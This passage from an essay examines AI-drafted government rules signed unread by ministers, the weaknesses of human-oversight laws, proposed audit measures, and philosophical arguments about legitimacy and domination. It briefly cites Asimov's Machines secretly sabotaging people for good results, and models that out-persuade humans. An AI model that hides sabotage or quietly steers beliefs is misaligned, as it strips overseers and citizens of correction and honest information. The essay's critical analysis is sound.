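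American courts have since allowed such questioning mainly when there are strong signs of bad faith. An honest minister who signs AI-written drafts unread would show no such signs. The Kansas City case also concerned charges set after a formal hearing, and courts demand less of officials who make general rules.

An English case from 2005 is a more useful source of general rules. Health food sellers challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, partly because the minister had not been told everything about the expert evidence. The Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister should be treated as knowing whatever the department knows. But it upheld the ban because the law did not require the minister to consider the missing information.

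Anglers could use the same argument if the retrieval system left an important study out of the fertiliser file. They would first have to discover that the study was missing, and then show that it mattered enough.

### Registers and requests for records

Governments publish some of the information needed for such a challenge. Central departments in Britain are supposed to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

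In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government and found only 5 per cent of them in the public algorithm register. American federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024, over twice as many as the year before, and marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. Their inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and most military uses.

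All three lists have grown since then, but a longer list is not necessarily more complete. The Dutch figure is the most informative because auditors counted the systems separately and compared their count with the register. The American inventory is far longer, but without a similar count nobody can tell what share of the uses it includes.

Even a complete register would only list tools and their official purposes. An entry might read "document assistant, agriculture ministry, output reviewed by staff", which would be true whether staff rewrote every draft or none. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that governments need auditable systems and somebody who can answer for "who did what, when". That requires a log of each decision. The same article cites a 2025 survey in which only 29 per cent of British people trusted their government to use AI accurately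 and fairly, so officials have some reason to volunteer more information.

A freedom-of-information request can come closer to showing how a single decision was made, as *New Scientist* showed when it obtained Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. British law covers records of official business even if a minister keeps them in a private account. But a department can refuse if finding the records would cost more than £600, or if they concern policymaking and keeping them secret would serve the public better.

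Transcripts like Kyle's also don't show whether the chatbot's answers changed anything the minister did. A requester has to suspect that a conversation exists before asking for it. In Britain, deleting a record to block a request is a criminal offence only after somebody has made the request, so a minister who clears her chats every week may have no record left to disclose when a request arrives.

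### The safeguard as part of the façade

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that these policies share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes and often override it in the wrong cases. Second, the promise of human review allows agencies to adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify.

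If both points are right, the law has made the reviewer part of the façade, because her signature gives the decision legitimacy without determining it. Without a reviewer, the agency would at least have to defend the algorithm.

Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to explain why it suits the decision and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, under Green's proposal. The public would then get a chance to review the plan. A department could still meet these requirements without effective oversight if it tested the oversight on alert volunteers and then gave the real work to tired staff.

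His first point is too strong if it means that people can never oversee these systems effectively. Workers in Allegheny County noticed some faulty risk scores, and Kentucky's judges often ignored recommendations rather than approving them automatically. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, a good enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The Polish clerks had the legal power to change a profile but little time to understand the case. A law that guarantees only the power to override therefore secures just one of these four conditions.

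Appeals offer better evidence that human review can work. In Michigan, judges overturned most of the MiDAS fraud findings that people appealed. Those judges did not work for the team that ran the software, and they heard from people who knew the facts and wanted to win. A reviewer who signs off on a decision before it takes effect usually has neither advantage. But appeals help only people who bring them, and most people who received a wrongful MiDAS ruling did not appeal.

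Green's second point is stronger. Even if oversight works in one office, a rule that requires only a reviewer's name lets every other office claim that its oversight works too. The remedy is to make that claim depend on results, such as how many planted errors the reviewers catch, but no major oversight law requires this yet.

### Niu's four proposals

Niu accepts that nobody can see what an AI system "intends", and proposes changing the office that uses it. Unlike Article 22, these changes would apply to general rules, so they could help with the fertiliser limit. Because they all slow the work down, Niu expects few private firms to adopt them voluntarily, and looks to government purchasing standards and basic regulation.

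Niu would save the list of excluded documents described earlier, along with the query, the version of the document collection and the cut-off, so that an auditor could reconstruct the search. In a welfare office, a similar record would show which facts about a claimant the system had left out or given less weight. An auditor could read these records without examining the supplier's model, which avoids much of the trade-secret problem in the SCHUFA case. The anglers would also have evidence to use in court.

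The main drawback is reading time. If a search rejects 3,000 documents and a specialist spends 30 seconds on each, one file takes 25 hours. Fifty rules a year would take 1,250 hours, or most of her working year. The ministry would soon ask her to check only a sample, and later perhaps only to confirm that the list exists. By then, the reason given for rejecting nearly every document might be "redundant", which could equally describe a duplicate or an inconvenient study. Someone could detect this decline in scrutiny by counting how often anyone opens the list and how often a document from it goes back into the file.

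A waiting period before approval achieves little on its own, because a minister can wait and then sign the same draft. Niu would therefore require officials to do something before approving an important draft, such as request more evidence, inspect the sources or write down their reasons. This would reverse the incentive in the Polish job centres, where clerks had to justify themselves only when they disagreed with the program.

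Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that made users think before relying on an AI system's advice, for example by having them decide first or wait for the answer. People followed wrong advice less often than when they were given ordinary explanations of the advice. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. The participants were choosing meals for a study, so the effect in a ministry is uncertain.

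The rule would delay every draft, including the good ones, and the delay could be serious in an outbreak of animal disease. Officials would also have a strong motive to get round the rule. They could paste in last week's reasons or ask the chatbot to write new ones, and these careful-looking reasons would make blind approval harder to detect than before.

A team rewarded for raising the share of accepted drafts should not also decide whether the system is safe to use. Niu would give an independent group the power to block a release, and would want the group's records to include releases it had blocked.

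That means paying for a second group of specialists, which a small ministry may not be able to find. If a supplier retrains the model abroad, the ministry's group can reject the new version but cannot supervise the retraining. Formal independence may also make little difference when both groups report to the same minister, who wants the system running before the election.

Niu warns elsewhere that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it, and his proof of independence has this weakness. If auditors expect to see blocked releases, the group can hold up an update every spring over missing paperwork and let doubtful updates through. A better check is to ask what the group blocked and whether the faults it found would have changed any decisions.

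Under a rule of mandatory counter-arguments, every important draft would come with a case against it, and an official would record how she resolved the disagreement. Niu hopes this would make objections routine, so that challenging a bad proposal would not depend on an unusually brave official. The experiment on reporting illegal content gives some support, since people corrected the AI more often when it presented evidence for and against each option.

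Giving officials a written criticism alongside each proposal adds to the reading of people who already have too much. The official must also know enough about the subject to judge the criticism. If she is deciding on river pollution and knows little about rivers, she will approve whichever side seems to win a debate she can't follow. If one model writes both the proposal and the criticism, both may leave out the same option, such as a ban on spreading manure in winter.

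Required dissent can also be less effective than sincere dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than one assigned to play devil's advocate. The ministry would therefore do better to give the draft and its list of excluded documents to an angling association and a farmers' union, though it would have to publish its plans earlier and put up with the lobbying.

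A parliamentary committee could check each year how many of these objections had changed a draft. If none out of fifty had, the drafts might still have been excellent, so some members would have to read a few of the objections themselves.

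## Does it matter who decides if the decisions are good?

Waiting periods, counter-arguments and independent auditors take time and money. Suppose the agriculture minister signs her AI system's fertiliser rules without reading them. Under those rules, the rivers get cleaner, farm incomes stay steady and nobody pays a wrongful fine. A taxpayer could fairly ask what the checks are for.

### The case for judging by results

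People already obey rules they can't check. Few patients could explain how a regulator set the maximum dose of a medicine, and few voters could defend their central bank's last interest rate decision. They defer because experts decide better than they would, just as the minister in Aghion and Tirole's model gains by deferring to a good adviser. The instrumental view of democracy applies the same reasoning to government. It holds that elections deserve support because they produce better government than the alternatives, so a method that produced still better government would deserve more support.

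Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for AI rule from three premises. Politics should first establish a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them. Governments should then carry out the best policies. In some complex areas, AI is better than people at finding those policies.

Sætra sets technical doubts aside by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and limits and returns policies. It beats human experts in rigorous tests and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He thinks a society with such a box would have good reason to use it. Most people take little part in politics now, and politicians rarely follow how their economists arrived at a tax proposal. They judge the proposal by what it is supposed to achieve, and could judge the box's policies the same way.

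The third premise is an assumption about future technology, and Sætra says that his paper is void until it comes true. He also requires that people choose society's basic values democratically, that somebody supervise the system and answer for it, and that there be a backup if it fails. He warns against "AI creep", in which AI spreads through government almost unnoticed, without political design or democratic input. His defence therefore covers AI rule that a society has openly chosen. Rule behind a political façade does not meet his conditions, because a minister who signs whatever the system sends is not supervising it, and voters who don't know about the system cannot give it a direction.

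His division between values and policies is harder to defend because, as Habermas argued, somebody still has to weigh fish against farm incomes. If parliament votes for clean rivers and thriving farms, several different limits would be consistent with that goal. Parliament could add instructions about small farms, winter spreading and manure tanks, but to cover everything it would have to write the rule itself. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* makes a related objection, that people form their preferences in the course of governing and that officials reshape a policy as they carry it out. A member of parliament may not realise she cares about small farms until she sees a draft that would ruin them.

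Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, and suggests that citizens could help to design the algorithms. His example is WeBuildAI, where participants helped to shape a program for distributing donated food. The program made deliveries more efficient and made them seem fairer. But a food charity has one fairly clear task. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science can determine what a whole society should optimise for.

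Sætra has since become more concerned with defending democracy than his paper's title suggests. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

### How long a mistake lasts

Even somebody who cares only about results has a reason to care whether the public knows who decides. Suppose officials working alone produce rules worth 8 points a year, while an AI system produces rules worth 10. The system works well for 20 years on average. Then an update spoils it, and its rules are worth nothing until someone notices and replaces it, which takes D years. Its long-run average is

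10 × 20 / (20 + D)

If people find the fault in one year, the average is about 9.5, well above the officials. If they take five years, it is exactly 8, and the advantage is gone. If they take ten, about as long as it took for the press to report the faults in the Post Office's Horizon software, it is 6.7.

The numbers are invented, but a façade would tend to make D longer, because nobody looks for faults in a system they don't know is making the decisions. The effect would be smaller where the harm is easy to see. Anglers would report dead fish no matter who had set the limit. But they might blame the minister and get a new one, who would sign the next draft from the same faulty system.

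### Rule that people can't follow

This calculation would not apply to a system that never failed, but some philosophers would still object to such a system. One of the best-known objections is in Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, which can happen without any machine seizing power. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

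Danaher thinks that both results and procedures matter. A court that obtained accurate evidence by cruelty would be illegitimate, in his view, and so would a respectful procedure that led to terrible decisions. He adapts his argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that even if the people who know most would rule better, they would still need to justify their power in terms that others can understand and reasonably accept.

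Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where a program assigns each new item to any free shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the program's directions, and no one could keep track of the whole arrangement. This hardly matters in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks that when a government can fine people, they need more than a rough idea of what its programs are for. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, though not necessarily every line of code.

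A good fertiliser system might do fairly well by this standard. It could list the studies in its draft and explain why 170 is better than 150, and farmers could dispute each step. But a language model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer, so the farmers might be disputing reasons that didn't affect the limit. Human officials also make up reasons afterwards, which is why Danaher and Sætra disagree less about machines than about what to compare them with. Sætra asks whether AI would be worse than the government people have. Danaher replies that deference to experts is at best a compromise, and that its existence is no reason to extend it.

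Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads officials to violate their duties and the public's rights, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Critics of rule by algorithm would therefore need a different argument. This is a serious problem for Danaher if a society has openly handed decisions to a machine, but less so if a minister still signs them. She has duties, including a duty to give farmers her reasons, and she can't fulfil it if she doesn't know why the limit is 170.

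### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit makes an argument that does not depend on whether anyone understands the system. He revived the republican idea of liberty, which dates from ancient Rome and is unrelated to today's republican parties. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Pettit uses the word "domination" for being subject to such power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans equated freedom with not being under anyone's power, "even a benevolent and protective despot".

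*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes Pettit's comparison of a person's options to a row of doors. Freedom requires that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper be able to shut or hide one while facing almost no consequences. People protect themselves through "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs them.

By this test, the quality of the fertiliser rule doesn't matter. If parliament can ban the system and the department can still write rules without it, voters have a good deal of antipower, even if the system drafts everything. But if the specialists have gone and every possible government would need the system, voters can change the minister and still be under the system's power.

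It is less clear who the master would be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination as one party steering another's choices to serve its own ends, and says the wrong lies more in the illegitimate influence than in who benefits. A drafting program may have no ends of its own, in which case the master might be the supplier, who can change the model's priorities overnight, or a senior official who controls its settings. If nobody could steer the program, voters would have lost control without gaining a master. Pettit's theory does not fit that case well, though most people would still think something had gone wrong.

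Good decisions can also end with the next election. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its own officials. If a decent minister replaces two hundred reluctant officials with a system that carries out her instructions perfectly, her rules may be excellent. But her successor may be less decent, and will inherit a department where nobody refuses to carry out bad instructions.

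### What is wrong with a façade

Danaher's and Pettit's objections apply even when nobody is deceived. If a parliament openly gave a model the power to set fertiliser limits, Danaher would still ask whether farmers could follow the model's reasoning, and Pettit would still ask whether voters could take the power back.

A façade adds a separate wrong, because people act on a false account of who rules them. An angler spends her Sunday writing to a minister who had no part in choosing the limit. A farmer helps vote the minister out over it, which punishes somebody who only signed the rule and leaves its real source in place. Both would have been misled even if 170 were the ideal limit.

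Immanuel Kant gave a test for this in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls later required the principles of a just society to be publicly known. In the minister's case, the test is whether the government could announce that the system picks the limits and she signs them. The government has no need to pretend if people would still accept the rules after hearing this, but if they would stop, their obedience depended on not knowing how the limits were set.

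The test allows some secrets. Police don't announce a raid beforehand, but parliament can openly debate the law that allows unannounced raids. A government could likewise keep some of a model's settings confidential to stop people gaming it, as long as it was open about what the model decides.

Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, if the consequences were better that way. Asimov's Machines follow this policy when they conceal their small acts of sabotage. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The practical weakness of this view is that only the people keeping the secret judge whether the consequences are good.

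Williams went further in essays published as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He held that a state must justify its power to everyone it rules, since otherwise it is just the strong controlling the weak. He added that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. For example, a king cannot show that his rule is rightful by pointing to subjects whom his own priests have taught to revere him.

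A façade is open to this objection because the debates, signatures and televised cabinet meetings help to produce the acceptance that the government then cites. AI could make the problem worse if citizens also formed their opinions of the government by talking to models that it or its supplier had tuned. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) judged that models' political messages were roughly as persuasive as people's. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than champion debaters.

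Williams's principle has to be used with care, though, because he was writing about coercive power, and an argument from a chatbot isn't coercion. States also run schools, so every government has some influence on what its citizens believe. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A farmer might learn that a model's arguments had persuaded him to accept the limit, check the studies himself and still agree with it.

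### Ceremony that everyone understands

Much of public life is ceremony, and most of it is harmless. The British monarchy, as Bagehot described it, is still an example. A minister's signature also sets the date a rule takes effect and gives people someone to complain to. If the signature became ceremonial like the monarchy, and children learned this at school, nobody would be misled.

This answers the complaint about deception but leaves Pettit's. The King's signature is harmless because voters can remove the prime minister, who does decide. Behind an agriculture minister with a purely ceremonial role there might be nobody they could remove. The arrangements need separate judgements:

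| What the view requires | The system decides in secret | It decides openly and parliament can end it | It decides openly but nobody can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | Met while results last | Met while results last | Met while results last |
| People can understand and take part (Danaher) | Not met | Depends on the system | Depends, but taking part changes little |
| No unchecked master (Pettit) | Not met | Largely met | Not met |
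| Grounds that survive publicity (Kant) | Not met if acceptance depends on the secret | Met | Met |

The last column deserves more attention because a country could be completely honest about its dependence on AI and still be unable to do anything about it.

### What people will accept

Experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people believe that a government's rule is rightful. They can't show whether that rule is rightful, but they do show what a government would gain by keeping a person as its public face.

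*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment with 572 people that compared EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the quality of the process and the results no differently when politicians and AI decided together than when politicians decided alone. They tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate.

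The politicians in the mixed arrangement really took part. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) come closer to testing a nominal role. They described public decisions to survey participants and varied the decisions' importance, the data used, the number of errors and whether a person oversaw the algorithm. Adding a person raised perceived legitimacy even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The gain was greatest for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care.

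If a human reviewer makes a system more acceptable whether or not she catches its mistakes, a government can get most of the political benefit of review without giving reviewers the time that real review takes. A useful follow-up study would tell half of the participants that the reviewer approves nearly everything unread, and measure how much of the gain in acceptance remains.

Newer evidence suggests that acceptance of this kind is fragile. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports experiments covering tax, welfare and law enforcement. When the descriptions emphasised risks such as the difficulty of reversing the change, people's trust and sense of control both dropped sharply. Under Kant's test, losing support in this way would count against a government. However, a description that dwells on risks can lower trust in almost anything, including human officials.

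The best evidence that people don't mind who decides comes from research unrelated to AI. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) used many experiments to compare how far people's acceptance of a decision depended on how it was made and on whether they liked it. Liking the outcome mattered far more. Farmers may therefore tolerate a limit that suits them almost regardless of who set it. By Williams's standard this proves little about legitimacy, but it suggests that a competent system would face few protests.

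### Deference or better citizens

Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks that democracies have prepared people for rule by AI. Under what he calls a "paradigm of deference", citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to politicians and specialists, and AI fits that habit. He fears that elections will end up choosing only "the supervisory committee overseeing an automated empire". He would object even if the AI were perfectly transparent, because an explained decision is still imposed. People also want others to treat them as equals whose voice counts, and a program can't do that.

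The last point is broader than Danaher's, since it applies even to a system that everybody understands. It also applies to much of present government, as Sorota admits. His evidence that people are losing the habit of judgement is weaker. He cites a Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results opened far fewer links, but they may have been saving time on questions they didn't much care about.

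The law professors Hartzog and Silbey are much more severe in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI systems, as now built, erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and they call the technology "a death sentence for civic institutions". If they are right, a ministry could produce good rules for years while losing its ability to adapt and to earn trust. The argument is plausible for a chatbot that replaces a colleague, but too sweeping for every use of AI. The Estonian tool, for example, found a costly mistake in gambling law that parliament could then debate and correct.

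In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page expects AI to make citizens harder to fool. He imagines people using their own AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and her past statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which using AI to investigate political questions improved their knowledge and their ability to tell true information from false. Ordinary internet searches produced similar gains, so the experiment supports AI as a convenient source more than as a transforming one. His other example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, which few volunteers would have the patience to do.

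For Page, this hopeful scenario depends on agents that serve their users and on companies having little central influence over what the agents tell users. Danaher considered the same remedy a decade earlier and doubted it, because ordinary people would depend on whoever built their assistants, while governments and large companies would hold most of the data. He also described chess teams of one person and one computer, in which a top player could weaken the team by second-guessing the computer. Citizens might likewise get the best answers by deferring to their assistants, but they would then be relying on AI judgement just as their government does. An assistant that shows a voter two contradictory speeches by a minister avoids most of these problems, because she can read the speeches herself.

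Page's bad scenario uses much the same technology. East Germany's secret police had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. A government could use AI to watch everyone for far less money. It would also no longer need informants, some of whom might have kept quiet about a neighbour.

AI can also help people decide things together, which is Noveck's hope in *Reboot* (2026). Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which language models wrote statements meant to win the support of a whole group. Participants preferred these to statements written by people, and the participants' views moved closer together. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, one of Sorota's examples, sorts thousands of public comments to show where people agree and disagree, and leaves people to make the recommendations. Someone should still check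 what this sorting omits.

An agriculture ministry could use the same model in two ways. It could ask for the best fertiliser limit and have a rule within a week, or it could use the model to help farmers and anglers work out a limit they can both accept, which might take months and leave the rivers slightly dirtier. Somebody who cares only about results would choose the first. The farmers and anglers might not, but if politics were a façade, nobody would think to ask them, because everyone would believe the minister had already weighed the options.
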